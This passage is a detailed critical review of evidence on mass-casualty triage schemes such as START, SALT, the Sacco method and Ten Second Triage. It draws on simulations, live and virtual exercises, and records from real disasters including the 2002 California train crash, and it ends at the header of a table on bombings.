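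Across 15 combinations of severity and ambulance numbers, each with 50 casualties, the rule cut the death rate among red and yellow patients by an average of 0 to 6.8% compared with START. The largest reduction came with five ambulances making half-hour round trips, close to the slowest transport in Navin and colleagues' simulations. The average red patient in the five-ambulance scenario had about a 40% chance of surviving if transported at once, so START's first trips were far less wasteful than in those simulations. With milder casualties and ten or more ambulances, the rule made no difference.

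Mills's rule still did better than START when the true survival curves differed somewhat from the assumed ones. But all of those curves started from the same expert estimates. *ReSTART* (Mills, Argon and colleagues, 2014) calls for further validation before anyone uses the rule in the field.

### Who tested it, and could responders use it?

In *Mass Casualty Triage*, the committee behind SALT objected that the validation was circular, because the same experts had helped to develop the rule and to validate it. It also objected that the registry patients hadn't been hurt in mass-casualty incidents. The developers replied that the experts had nothing to do with the triage rules or the simulations. The experts may not have worked on either, but their numbers still determine both the plan and its score. Two of the 11 experts in the 2009 study, Robert Buckman and William Long, had also co-written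 the team's earlier papers on the method.

The developers' better reply is that their estimates of decline are imperfect, but START and SALT don't estimate it at all. They go too far in saying that those schemes assume no decline, since red patients go first under START because they are supposed to be the least able to wait. But START doesn't quantify this assumption, which makes it harder to check or correct.

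Some of the method's advocates also had a financial interest in it. In *Triage is Broken*, an article attacking colour-coded triage, Navin and Waddell disclose that Navin co-invented the method and was president and co-founder of ThinkSharp, the company that sells it, and that Waddell was the company's vice president. Mills quotes Kahn and colleagues' 2010 observation that the company's principals had written and funded every published article on the method. The funding claim isn't quite right, because the US Navy's research office paid for part of the 2009 study. Cross and Cicero have since independently tested the score, but not the decline estimates or the number of lives saved.

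The SALT committee called the method a "proprietary computer-based algorithm". The developers answer that anyone can add up the score by hand, and that the software is used only afterwards, to plan transport. The triage officer phones a dispatcher with the number of casualties at each score, how fast ambulances can load and the number of helicopter landing sites. The dispatcher enters these and reads back a plan, such as sending two patients who scored six to the community hospital and two who scored four by helicopter to the university trauma centre. According to the developers, the call typically takes less than a minute.

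Critics doubt that this would work in the first chaotic minutes. According to a review of one bridge collapse response that Mills cites, no casualty data would have been entered by the time the patients left. Mills also thinks responders would have little intuitive sense of why the computer produced a given order. One published example prioritized patients by score in the order 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, and some scores returned to the top later.

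For incidents without a working phone or computer, the developers offer a printed card. If the triage officer expects to clear the scene within an hour, the sample card puts patients with a score of 4 first, then 5 and 6, with 8 and above last. If the officer expects it to take three hours or more, the card puts 6 first, then 7 and 8, and moves the 4s behind the 10s. In Navin and colleagues' simulations, fixed rules of this kind came within one survivor of the optimum every time, which largely answers the complaint about software. But the officer has to guess early on how long the scene will take to clear, and a wrong guess can move a patient with a score of 8 from near the front of the queue to the back.

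Scoring may also be slower. According to the SALT committee, the developers' figures are 45 seconds per patient for the Sacco method and 30 for START. For one responder with 60 casualties, the difference adds 15 minutes. The 2009 simulations leave out this delay because they give both methods the same transport rate. However, in an exercise the developers ran, crews cleared the scene faster with the Sacco method.

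The developers plan to improve the estimates by having crews score every trauma patient every day. That would keep refining the survival curve but would add little data on long waits, because on an ordinary day the ambulance leaves for hospital as soon as it can. Waddell and Navin (2009) report in *The Okaloosa Experience* that crews in Okaloosa County, Florida, used the method on every trauma patient for 24 months. The county had no mass-casualty incident in that time.

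## Exercises with actors, manikins and virtual patients

An emergency service can stage a mass-casualty incident, with actors or manikins as the injured, instead of waiting for a real one as Okaloosa County's crews did. Researchers can watch people use a triage scheme in these exercises, which they can't do with a registry or a linear program. But the organisers invent the patients, so they also have to decide which triage tags are correct.

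### How organisers build and score an exercise

*Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13 large exercises that an Italian disaster medicine centre ran between 2012 and 2022. The organisers based the number and severity of casualties on reports of similar real events. Each actor wore make-up wounds, learned a storyboard for how to behave as time passed or they received treatment, and carried a card listing vital signs that changed during the exercise. Responders simulated treatment. To give a drip, for example, they put it beside the actor, said what they were doing, and stayed for as long as the real procedure would take. The actors recorded the triage tags they were given and the time of each step.

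The cards contained every measurement START needs, and the correct tag was the one START gives for those measurements. Responders gave the correct tag to 912 of 1,090 casualties (83.6%), a more urgent tag to 137 and a less urgent tag to 41.

This measures adherence to the procedure. Suppose an actor plays the bus driver with the hidden bleed, whom START makes yellow. A medic who notices his racing heart and tags him red might save a real patient's life, but the exercise counts the tag as over-triage. Something like this seems to have happened, because over-triage became about 43% more likely relative to a correct tag for every 30 extra beats a minute on a casualty's card, although START ignores heart rate. Carenzo and colleagues suspect that clinicians were adding their own judgement. The exercises can't show whether that judgement would have helped, because the actors had no injuries.

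At least a quarter of the 41 under-triaged casualties had a heart rate of zero, so they were presumably meant to be dead. The scoring apparently ranked black above red, so a responder who tagged one of them red was counted as under-triaging.

### What the reviews found

*Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (Marcussen et al., 2023) reviews 15 studies of exercises with actors. Nine tested START and three tested SALT. Three of the 15 studies didn't report how they set the correct triage categories, and the other 12 used six methods. In seven, the researchers decided the categories themselves. The other five each used a different method: rounds of expert voting, a computer, the outcome expected from the symptoms, patient records from a trauma registry, and the decisions of three emergency physicians.

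The exercises differed in most other respects too. Training beforehand lasted from 15 minutes to two days, and immediate casualties made up 19% to 40% of the total. Some responders had a printed flowchart and others worked from memory. In one study, people using the Sacco method followed every step more consistently than people using START, so a comparison of the two results would partly reflect how closely each group followed its instructions.

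The reviewers rated all 15 studies at risk of bias, mostly because the papers gave too little detail to judge. None cited a protocol written in advance, and six had possible conflicts of interest, usually because an author had helped develop the scheme. The reviewers had planned to compare accuracy across schemes, but they judged the studies too varied to pool and made a description of their differences the main result.

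One of the 15 is a New York fire department drill that simulated a train collision with a blast and a chemical release. *Triage accuracy at a multiple casualty incident disaster drill* (Schenker, Goldstein and colleagues, 2006) reports that ambulance staff, who had learned START earlier but had no refresher, used it to triage 78% of 130 actors correctly. When the organisers changed a casualty's condition partway through, staff correctly re-triaged only 62% of those casualties.

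Marcussen and colleagues' figures for the drill's errors can't be right. They put over-triage at 11% and under-triage at 22%, which together with the 78% makes 111%. The supplement to their review shows why: the under-triage calculation includes 13 casualties whom it had already counted as over-triaged. Without them, 15 of the 130 were under-triaged, or 12%, and the total comes to 130 as it should. (The supplement's table itself adds up to only 101 casualties, apparently because it leaves out 29 correct tags.)

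*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) gathered 32 studies of START, mostly simulations, some of them on paper or a computer. It could pool overall accuracy from 24 of the studies.

| START result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Correct tags, all casualties | 73% |
| Over-triage | 14% |
| Under-triage | 10% |
| Correct tags, green casualties | 87% |
| Correct tags, black casualties | 85% |
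| Correct tags, red casualties | 80% |
| Correct tags, yellow casualties | 66% |

Responders may do worst on yellow partly because they can triage these patients either too high or too low. Results in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%, so the 73% is a poor guide to what any particular service should expect.

Franc and colleagues conclude that START isn't accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool. But 22 of the 32 studies didn't specify a reference standard, and the rest usually used expert opinion. The team says most of the studies tested whether people assign casualties to the four groups consistently, not whether the groups predict who needs treatment. If a paramedic forgets the cut-off for breathing rate, a printed card might solve the problem without a new scheme, but a paramedic who applied START perfectly would still put the bus driver in the yellow area.

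### The Ten Second Triage field test

Park and colleagues tested Ten Second Triage on 37 casualties of a staged attack with vehicles, knives and a bomb. Four were manikins and the rest were actors, including four amputees. The 55 responders came from ambulance, police and fire services, and worked in teams of ten plus a leader. Eleven casualties needed 14 quick treatments between them, such as a tourniquet or an opened airway, and a bystander beside each one kept time.

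The comparison tool was the NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT), which relies on measured vital signs. The "last treatment" column gives the time until all eleven casualties had received the treatment they needed.

| Run | Team | Tool | Time to tag all 37 | Last treatment | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambulance A | MITT | 1,500 s | 1,377 s | 73.0% |
| 2 | Ambulance B | Ten Second | 360 s | 340 s | 89.2% |
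| 3 | Police A | Ten Second | 420 s | 320 s | 78.4% |
| 4 | Fire | Ten Second | 360 s | 416 s | 70.3% |
| 5 | Police B | Ten Second | 300 s | 185 s | 73.0% |
| 6 | Ambulance A | Ten Second | 480 s | 409 s | 86.5% |
| 7 | 20 from all services | Ten Second | 300 s | 233 s | 89.2% |
| 7, second stage | Ambulance A | MITT | 900 s | – | 81.1% |
| 8 | 20 from all services | Ten Second | 420 s | 158 s | 75.7% |
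| 8, second stage | Ambulance B | MITT | 1,020 s | – | 83.8% |

Tagging all the casualties took an average of 377 seconds with Ten Second Triage, or about 10 seconds per casualty, compared with about 40 seconds per casualty for MITT alone. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 80.3% for Ten Second Triage and 79.3% for MITT.

The design put MITT at a disadvantage. Only one run used MITT on its own, and it came first, before anyone had seen the scene. Its team had 15 minutes of training on the tool, whereas everyone had 30 minutes on Ten Second Triage. Later runs used the same casualties in new positions, and many of the responders had taken part in an earlier run.

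Even so, the difference in speed is probably real. Ambulance B was new to the exercise in run 2 and still finished in less than a quarter of the time Ambulance A took in run 1. Familiarity didn't obviously speed people up, since Ambulance A was slower in run 6 than Ambulance B was in run 2. The staff running the exercise also gave the vital signs to responders using MITT, which saved them the time they would have spent measuring at a real incident. The exact ratio is unreliable, though, because the fairest comparison had only one team on each side.

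The accuracy comparison is much weaker. The 79.3% for MITT includes the second stages of runs 7 and 8, in which crews reassessed casualties after colleagues had already triaged and treated them. MITT alone scored 73.0%, but that is 27 out of 37 casualties, too few to show that MITT is worse. The investigators wrote the answer keys, which also seem to have differed between the two tools. They based MITT's on the vital signs they thought each injury would cause, and Ten Second Triage's on the injury and how the actor presented.

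Park and colleagues also report that healthcare and non-healthcare responders performed similarly, but their figures show a gap. In the runs with a single service, ambulance crews using Ten Second Triage correctly triaged 65 of 74 casualties (88%), while police and firefighters correctly triaged 82 of 111 (74%). The ambulance crews under-triaged nobody, and the police and firefighters under-triaged 11 people. Five runs are too few to establish the size of the gap, but a service planning to have police officers triage casualties should take it seriously.

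The abstract gives a mean of 491 seconds for delivering life-saving treatment with Ten Second Triage, but the seven runs in the table average 294. The most likely explanation is an arithmetic error, since adding all eight times, including MITT's 1,377 seconds, and dividing by seven gives 491. The error makes the new tool look slower than it was. Runs 7 and 8 had twice as many responders, so the fairest figure is the average for runs 2 to 6, which is 334 seconds, or about 17 minutes faster than MITT. However, the 14 treatments included rescue breaths for a child, which only MITT prompts, so the two sets of times may not cover quite the same work.

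The "10 seconds per casualty" is the elapsed time divided by 37 casualties, with ten or twenty people working at once. In the runs with ten responders, each casualty took about 104 seconds of responders' time, including walking and treatment. At that rate, a police officer working alone would need about an hour for all 37. Park and colleagues say their tool is faster than two schemes that took 29 and 71 seconds per casualty in earlier studies, but that holds only if those studies calculated their times in the same way.

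### A hospital exercise with location tags

Hospitals sort casualties again on arrival. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues, March 2026) describes an exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital in which 91 actors played casualties of a boiler explosion. Staff knew the date but had no extra training, and most had to travel in after the alarm. The actors and 75 of the staff wore tags that located them to within a metre twice a second.

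Two emergency nurses glanced at each arrival and sent the vehicle to one of two entrances. A surgeon and an anaesthetist then triaged the patient with the hospital's own algorithm. Of the 69 patients the system tracked, the nurses classified 53 correctly (76.8%) and the doctors 52 (75.4%), so the longer assessment was no more accurate overall. But the nurses' decision may have influenced the doctors, who met each patient at the entrance the nurses had chosen.

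The doctors gave yellow tags to eight patients who should have been tagged red. The abstract describes this as under-triage in 11.6% of red cases, but 11.6% is eight out of all 69 patients. The organisers had planned for 30% of casualties to be red. If the tracked patients had the same mix, about 21 were red, and the doctors under-triaged nearly 40% of them.

The tags also showed that patients stayed at the triage point for an average of 59 seconds if tagged red, 173 if tagged yellow and 205 if tagged green. Red patients whom the doctors wrongly tagged yellow averaged 192 seconds, so haste probably didn't cause those errors. However, these times run until someone moved the patient on, so they may include waiting for transport.

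The most useful finding was that six of the seven patients wrongly tagged green instead of yellow were blast victims with deafness and bleeding from the ear. One such mistake could be bad luck or bad acting, but six suggest that the staff didn't recognise those signs as a warning or that the algorithm didn't include them. The hospital can now train staff to spot the signs and add them to the algorithm, and no real patient was sent to the wrong area in the process.

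In the New York drill, security and decontamination delayed the start of triage in the treatment area until 40 minutes after the drill began, a problem that comparing START with SALT would not have revealed.

### Virtual patients

Virtual reality headsets let hundreds of people face identical casualties at far lower cost than a day with actors. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* (Kman, Way and colleagues, 2025) tested 282 ambulance staff, medical students and trainee doctors in a virtual subway bombing with 11 patients, after a short lesson on SALT. Participants tagged 75.8% of the patients correctly. Of the ambulance staff, 87% controlled all the life-threatening bleeding, compared with 50% of the students and trainees. Those who succeeded took 5.3 minutes on average, a figure that excludes the 64 participants who left at least one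 patient bleeding.

Participants did worst with delayed patients, tagging only half of them correctly. Many, especially students and trainees, tagged patients by their initial appearance instead of their condition after treatment. Under SALT, a tourniquet that works can move a patient from red to yellow, but experts disagree about such cases, as they would about the woman at the county fair. A participant who tagged such a patient red misapplied SALT but didn't necessarily misjudge the patient.

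Kman and colleagues argue that the simulator is a valid test because experienced staff scored better on it. Baetzner, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality*, used the same reasoning, which psychologists call known-groups validation. They put 76 people through five virtual road accidents. Paramedics and emergency physicians were faster and more accurate than hospital nurses, medical students and other doctors, and much more efficient at radioing information to the control centre. Where they looked on arrival made no measurable difference. Participants' ratings of their own performance didn't correlate with any objective measure, so asking people how an exercise went may be a poor way to judge it.

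Known-groups validation shows that a score is related to expertise, but it can't show that a person with a higher score would save more lives or that the scheme they used is good. Kman and colleagues' validation also carries some risk of circularity, because three of the investigators wrote the answer key and the team adjusted the scoring over time in response to feedback from ambulance staff, the group that then did better. Two of the investigators have a stake in the company that now sells the simulator.

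Stuby, Fehlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, used simulated patients to determine the correct triage categories instead of assigning them by hand. The simulation modelled each patient's heart, lungs and brain as they got worse over time, and a patient counted as immediate if they would die within an hour without treatment. Hospital records can't show whether a treated patient would have died without treatment. The team randomly assigned 71 people at a Swiss conference to use either the NARU Triage Sieve, which Britain has since dropped, or SwissPre, which is more complex and includes checks for smoke inhalation. Each person triaged 30 simulated victims of a fire. The team excluded four people's results because of technical problems.

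The Sieve group averaged 17.1 correct decisions and the SwissPre group 15.5. This small difference disappeared when the team counted deaths within two hours instead of one. No patient had the noisy breathing that would have triggered one of SwissPre's extra checks, so the test did not cover that part of the scheme.

Both groups got little more than half the decisions right, well below the 75% to 85% typical of the exercises above. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but the Swiss participants probably scored lower because they could follow their scheme perfectly and still make decisions that didn't match the simulated body's condition. This makes the study a better test of agreement than most. But the body is only a model that prehospital experts judged to be sound, so it has some of the same weakness as the expert estimates behind the Sacco method.

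### Realism and validity

An exercise is realistic if it resembles a disaster, and valid if its score measures what the researchers want to know. An exercise with convincing wounds is still invalid if its answer key is wrong. A paper test can be valid for a narrow purpose, such as finding out whether people have learned the steps. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian trial that gave 400 lay responders 30 written cases. Those who had just learned START got 94.2% right and the others 59.8%, which is good evidence that a short lesson works. The trial also counted 91 "preventable deaths" in the trained group and 458 in the other, but these were only wrong answers on the written cases.

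Poor realism matters most when it favours one scheme over another. Marcussen and colleagues argue in their review that live exercises make complex schemes look better than they are. An actor can't fake a weak pulse or a falling blood pressure, so the organisers provide the numbers. Counting breaths in the dark takes much longer than hearing a number, and it can go wrong. The more measurements a scheme needs, the more effort the exercise saves its users. Real incidents are also more stressful, and the reviewers suspect that stress causes more mistakes with a complicated scheme than with a simple one.

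The part about measurement is hard to dispute. It strengthens the main result of the Ten Second Triage test, because the scheme that benefited from announced vital signs was still the slower one. This part could stop being true if responders start carrying sensors that report vital signs, as Carenzo and colleagues expect. The part about stress is more speculative, since none of these studies compared simple and complex schemes under both mild and severe stress.

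Not all exercises are relaxed. The Heidelberg staff rated their workload at 66.7 out of 100, while three-quarters of the medical studies in an earlier meta-analysis had averages of 61 or less. But the staff reported little frustration, and a high workload is different from the fear of a second bomb. They were also volunteers, who may be keener or more confident than colleagues who didn't take part.

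Organisers can script some deterioration. The Italian and German actors got worse on cue, and New York's results suggest that responders find changing patients harder to sort. But a scripted decline can't be evidence of benefit, because the organisers decide when it happens. If the storyboard has a man collapse after ten minutes without a tourniquet, a team that reaches him in eight has only met a time limit the organisers chose. Estimating how many real people would survive the same wait requires medical evidence from outside the exercise.

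Timing can be unrealistic too. In the Ten Second Triage test, ten or more responders walked in together and had tagged everyone within eight minutes. In the Italian exercises, the typical correctly tagged casualty waited 41 minutes for triage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real crews would arrive in stages, so their test measures how fast a team can work once on scene, not how soon a casualty would be tagged.

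Exercises are still good evidence about speed when the difference is as large as fourfold, and about whether people can use a scheme at all. Before the field test, nobody in Britain had trained police officers and firefighters from all the services to triage. After a half-hour lesson, they tagged nearly every casualty in five to seven minutes, though roughly a quarter of the tags were wrong. This rules out the worry that the tool is too difficult for them.

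Bad results in an exercise generally deserve more weight than good ones. As Franc and colleagues point out, a scheme that people can't apply reliably is unlikely to predict patients' needs well. If staff overlook bleeding ears in an exercise they knew was coming, they will probably overlook them after a real explosion. A team that does well might still fail in smoke and darkness, or might faithfully follow a scheme that sends the wrong people to hospital first.

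Marcussen and colleagues want researchers to agree on a standard protocol so that future exercises are easier to compare. Researchers would have to report how they chose the correct triage categories, whether responders had flowcharts and used them, and how closely responders followed the scheme. Experts would vote on design choices that are matters of preference, such as how to mix actors, who can make the scene more stressful, with manikins, which present identically every time. The reviewers would prefer to base the correct categories on records of people hurt in actual mass-casualty incidents, including which life-saving treatments they needed.

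## What records from real disasters show

Few mass-casualty incidents have left records good enough to check a triage scheme against. The fullest records come from Orange County, California, where a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on on 23 April 2002. Kahn and colleagues compared the START tags that paramedics assigned at the scene with the patients' outcomes in hospital. (Their abstract dates the crash to 2003, but the body of their paper and the title of the accident investigators' report give 2002.) They describe their study as the first of any mass-casualty scheme to use outcomes for all the victims triaged in a real disaster.

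### The California train crash

Paramedics triaged 163 people. One died at the scene, and 14 hospital charts were missing or blank, which left 148 patients. Kahn and colleagues had decided in advance that red was correct for patients who met the modified Baxt criteria, and yellow for those who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours.

| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
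|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

The triage tag was right for 66 patients (44.6%), too urgent for 79 and not urgent enough for three. The team had predicted that START would reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in every category, but no category reached both.

Only 2 of the 22 red tags were right, partly because so few people were critically hurt. The paper gives a specificity of 77.3% for red, but that calculation leaves out the 58 patients with green tags. With them included, the specificity is 86.3%, because crews kept 126 of the 146 patients who weren't critical out of the red category.

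The tags were better at ranking patients than at classifying them. When two patients with different outcomes were chosen at random, the one with the more serious outcome had the more urgent tag 81% of the time. The under-triage was also mild, as none of the three under-triaged patients needed intensive treatment. One had a chipped vertebra, one had concussion and a broken rib, and one had a spinal cord injury but could walk.

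Red-tagged patients reached hospital a median of 77 minutes after the crash, compared with about 140 minutes for yellow- and green-tagged patients. This is evidence that the tags affected who left first, which a registry study can't provide. The evidence is imperfect, because the investigators worked out some patients' tags partly by matching their travel times to county records. But 20 of the 22 red-tagged patients didn't need the faster trip. Yellow-tagged patients arrived no sooner than green-tagged ones, perhaps because nearly all the green-tagged patients travelled together on two large buses.

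Both critical patients died, one on arrival at hospital and the other about six weeks later, so the study has no example of a red tag saving a critical patient. It also has no clear example of harm from over-triage. The casualties were split among 13 hospitals, so the 20 unnecessary red tags probably didn't overwhelm any of them.

The conditions were unusually good because a county-wide mass-casualty drill happened to be due to start less than two miles away, about an hour after the collision. Volunteers and private ambulance staff had already gathered for it, and the paramedics were expecting to triage many people that day. A county that wasn't already preparing for a drill might do worse.

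Kahn and colleagues contrast their result with the 78% accuracy in the New York drill and conclude that simulations failed to predict how START would perform. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the drill measured whether staff gave the tags its organisers expected, not whether the tags matched what happened to patients in hospital.

### What two patients can establish

The paper reports a sensitivity of 100% for red, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.8% to 100%. The lower limit is easy to derive. If START's true sensitivity is *p*, the probability that it catches both of two critical patients is *p* × *p*. The interval excludes any value of *p* so low that a perfect result would happen less than 2.5% of the time, so the limit is where

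p² = 0.025, which gives p = √0.025 = 0.158.

A scheme that caught only 16% of critical patients in the long run would still catch both patients when there were only two about once in 40 tries, and a scheme that caught half would do so about one time in four.

With *n* critical patients and no misses, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*, so identifying ten out of ten gives 69%. To raise the limit above the 90% that Kahn and colleagues hoped for, START would have to identify 36 out of 36, and it would take 18 crashes like this one to produce that many critical patients. Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats each patient as a separate test, and a crew that misremembers a rule will tend to repeat the mistake with other patients.

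The same caution applies to the reassuring figure for green. Of the 28 patients who were truly red or yellow, crews wrongly tagged three as green, which gives a specificity of 89.3% (confidence interval 71.8% to 97.7%). The paper calls this acceptable, although it falls just short of the paper's own 90% standard.

### A bad rule, or a rule badly applied?

Kahn and colleagues scored the tag each patient received, whether or not the crew had followed START to assign it. Their 44.6% agreement therefore reflects both the scheme and how crews used it. That figure might be what a service needs when deciding whether to keep its current arrangements, but the study wasn't designed to show whether improving them requires changing the scheme or retraining the crews.

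According to their charts, six patients with yellow tags and one with a red tag were walking at the scene. START gives a green tag to anyone who can walk, so the crews didn't follow it in these cases. The rule would have given the right tags, since all seven patients were green by the hospital standard.

Among the patients who were truly green, 18 with yellow tags and four with red tags had been on backboards, the rigid boards that crews use to protect an injured spine. Crews apparently treated these patients as unable to walk, but a person strapped to a board can't walk even with uninjured legs. If the crews strapped people down before asking them to walk, the errors came from combining START with a separate spinal procedure, and studying either procedure alone would not reveal them.

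Some red tags seem to have come from a check that isn't in START. START tests whether a patient can follow commands, but paramedics gave red tags to several conscious patients who couldn't remember the crash. Of the six red-tagged patients who were truly green, three had a possible brief loss of consciousness or a gap in memory. Another seemed anxious and was breathing 30 times a minute, although START's breathing criterion for a red tag is more than 30.

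These clues allow a rough estimate of how much the crews' mistakes could have lowered accuracy. If the seven walkers had received green tags, accuracy would have been 73 out of 148, or 49%. If the 22 truly green patients on backboards could all have walked, and none were among those seven, tagging them green too would have raised it to 95 out of 148, or 64%. The scene records are too sparse to show whether the other 53 errors came from the rule or from the crews.

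### Other disasters, with other kinds of error

After a train crash in Taiwan, by contrast, under-triage was more common than over-triage. *Simple triage and rapid treatment protocol for emergency department mass casualty incident* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 47 victims whom nurses had triaged with START on arrival at one hospital. The tag matched the outcome category for 29 patients, while 16 were under-triaged and two were over-triaged.

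The two studies don't show that Taiwanese nurses are too relaxed or Californian paramedics too cautious. The Taiwanese study used a consensus-based standard, presumably the Lerner criteria or something close to them, which classifies patients as minor (green) only if they went home after very little treatment. A woman who walks in, has several hours of tests and treatment, and leaves that evening would probably be classified as minor in the Californian study but as delayed in the Taiwanese one, so a green tag would be correct in the first and under-triage in the second. The nurses also saw patients later than the paramedics did, and under hospital lights.

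Lin and colleagues found that START caught every immediate patient, so the 16 errors can't have included a critical patient whom nurses sent to wait. But the number of critical patients was again tiny. The paper reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.8% for predicting intensive care or death in the emergency department. With 47 patients, that specificity means START correctly classified either 45 out of 46 or 44 out of 45 patients without those outcomes, so the sensitivity is based on only one or two patients. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity is again 15.8% if there were two, and 2.5% if there was one.

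Some disasters have hardly any triage records to evaluate. When a Turkish Airlines jet crashed near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009, nine of the 135 people on board died at the scene. Three helicopter teams and 82 ambulances responded. Postma (2014), in *Brace For Impact!*, obtained hospital data for all 126 survivors but found very few records of triage at the scene and none of triage in hospital.

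The figures usually cited for that crash are 80% over-triage and 11% under-triage, but only about 12% of the casualties had triage tags. The error rates must therefore be based on either a small group that may not be typical or categories reconstructed afterwards. Crews may also have been least likely to fill in tags where the scene was most chaotic, which is where researchers most need data.

The Amsterdam outcomes are also weak evidence about whether triage worked. Survivors took a median of three and a half hours to reach an emergency department. Fifteen had an Injury Severity Score of at least 16, and nobody died in hospital. The absence of hospital deaths could mean that crews identified the most urgent patients and sent them first, or that everyone who could have died from delay had already died in the field.

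Postma argues that a detailed study of one exceptional event can help with many other kinds of event, because triage and the distribution of patients work the same way after an air crash, an explosion or the collapse of a flyover. This seems right for logistics. In Amsterdam, phone lines were overloaded, so some hospitals heard about the crash from the news before official channels reached them, which could happen after any disaster. The argument is less convincing for the accuracy of a triage scheme, which depends on the injuries.

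Researchers have tested five triage systems on data from the 2005 chlorine spill in Graniteville, South Carolina. Chlorine damages the lungs, so a victim may have no wound, need no operation and get worse over several hours. A reference standard based on surgery and bleeding fits such patients badly, and a triage system designed with crashes in mind might too.

A mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, on 3 August 2019 allows a rough comparison of survival under two triage methods. Ambulances and private cars took most of the wounded to two trauma centres. At one, a surgeon and an emergency physician triaged patients while also treating them. At the other, a doctor only triaged patients. In *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response*, McLean, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that 14 of 15 patients at the first hospital and 9 of 11 at the second were alive after 24 hours. They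 call the methods equivalent because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56).

With 26 patients, though, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The data are compatible with combined triage and treatment being anything from about 15 percentage points worse for survival to about 40 points better. The patients also weren't matched. Of the two who died early at the second hospital, one died of a heart attack during resuscitation, and the other was elderly and received only comfort care. The investigators couldn't get severity scores from that hospital. One of the 15 patients at the first hospital had arrived later by transfer, after surviving the most dangerous hours.

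### How often responders use formal triage

In El Paso's earlier drills, patients had arrived at the hospital already sorted, with coloured tags. On the day of the shooting they arrived without tags, and the first trauma centre didn't use any either. McLean and colleagues say the hospital's triage worked well anyway, helped by empty operating theatres and spare intensive care space.

Military medics rarely use formal triage either. Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, surveyed special operations medics about 29 mass-casualty events between 1996 and 2022, with a median of 15 casualties and three medical responders. They used four or more formal categories in only one event and never used coloured markers or a written algorithm. In the other 28 events, they sorted the living into two groups, under names like "urgent" and "non-urgent"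 or "dying now" and "dying later". Medics from three military branches, who had never met or trained together, arrived at much the same method.

*Triage in Action* (2025), a review of battlefield triage, reports that responders worked without colour-coded tags and five-category algorithms in 93% of cases. Rush and colleagues' count of one event with formal triage in 29 would make it 97%. The difference is probably trivial, because 27 of 29 is 93%. If the review used the same events, it may have counted one more as formal, or it may have counted the two in which medics marked casualties' positions at night with infrared lights. The 93% could also be a mistake, since it is the share of Rush and colleagues' events in which medics gave life-saving treatment. Or the review may include other cases. Until that is clear, it's safer to treat the two figures as one piece of evidence.

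This evidence could be biased, because the investigators surveyed medics they knew and started from the hypothesis that formal triage is too complex for real events. Some of the events were also decades old. Still, if formal triage were common, only a very strong selection effect would reduce it to one case out of 29. A more serious problem is that what a few commandos do under fire may not be a good guide to what a suburban ambulance service does at a motorway pile-up.

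The civilian evidence points the same way, though less dramatically. In a 2018 survey by Ryan and colleagues, which the military study cites, ambulance clinicians reported formal triage in 68.7% of training but only 16.3% of actual mass-casualty incidents. After the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, responders trained in START relied on clinical judgement and made little use of tags, and the critical patients had left the scene within an hour. At the 2017 Las Vegas festival shooting, bystanders drove many of the wounded to hospital in their own cars, with little triage of any kind beforehand.

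There are exceptions. The California paramedics used START in 2002, although they broke its rules when assigning several tags. In the Paris attacks of November 2015, doctors working with the police led systematic triage. James, Yordanov and colleagues later studied the attacks to look for a simple triage rule (*Assessment of the Mass Casualty Triage*, 2021).

It is unclear why responders so often did not use the triage schemes. The schemes may be too hard to remember from a yearly course. At San Bernardino, with 22 wounded, responders may have been able to see for themselves who needed to go first. They may also have been right not to stay near an active gunman to count breaths. None of these events shows whether responders who ignored the scheme did better or worse than they would have done with it.

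But the case for relying on registry studies is weaker if crews don't use the triage scheme. Suppose a registry shows that one scheme would find ten more critical patients per thousand casualties than another. A service that switches to it won't get that benefit in incidents where its crews improvise.

The US military has responded by changing the procedure to resemble what medics already do. Its committee on tactical combat casualty care now recommends triage in two passes, and the method is in the 2025 guidelines:

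1. On the first pass, responders look for anyone who needs life-saving treatment immediately. They check for massive bleeding first, then the airway, breathing, circulation, and finally hypothermia and head injury.
2. On the second, slower pass, they sort casualties as urgent, priority or routine. These match the categories the military already uses for evacuation.

Medics then reassess patients as conditions change. The method relies on clinical judgement at both stages, so a medic who is worried about a pale, quiet casualty can act on that worry without breaking a rule.

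The new method will probably be easier to follow under fire, and *Triage in Action* makes a reasonable case for that. The review draws on case reports, field surveys and military doctrine, which are good sources for what responders do and prefer. Testing whether the method puts the right people first would require survival outcomes for patients sorted by each method. A looser procedure may also be harder to check. If the correct category depends partly on a medic's judgement, an investigator can't tell from the chart that the medic misapplied the rule, as Kahn and colleagues could with the walking patients.

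### Over-triage and deaths after bombings

The main evidence that over-triage kills also comes from real disasters. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, gathered published reports on 220 bombings and 3,357 casualties. In the major incidents, differences in over-triage accounted for 84.5% of the variation in critical mortality, the death rate among critically injured people who initially survived the blast.

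In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, Frykberg (2002) later plotted the two rates for ten bombings or groups of bombings in one place and reported a correlation of 0.92.

| Bombing | Critically injured | Not critical, but sent to immediate care | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
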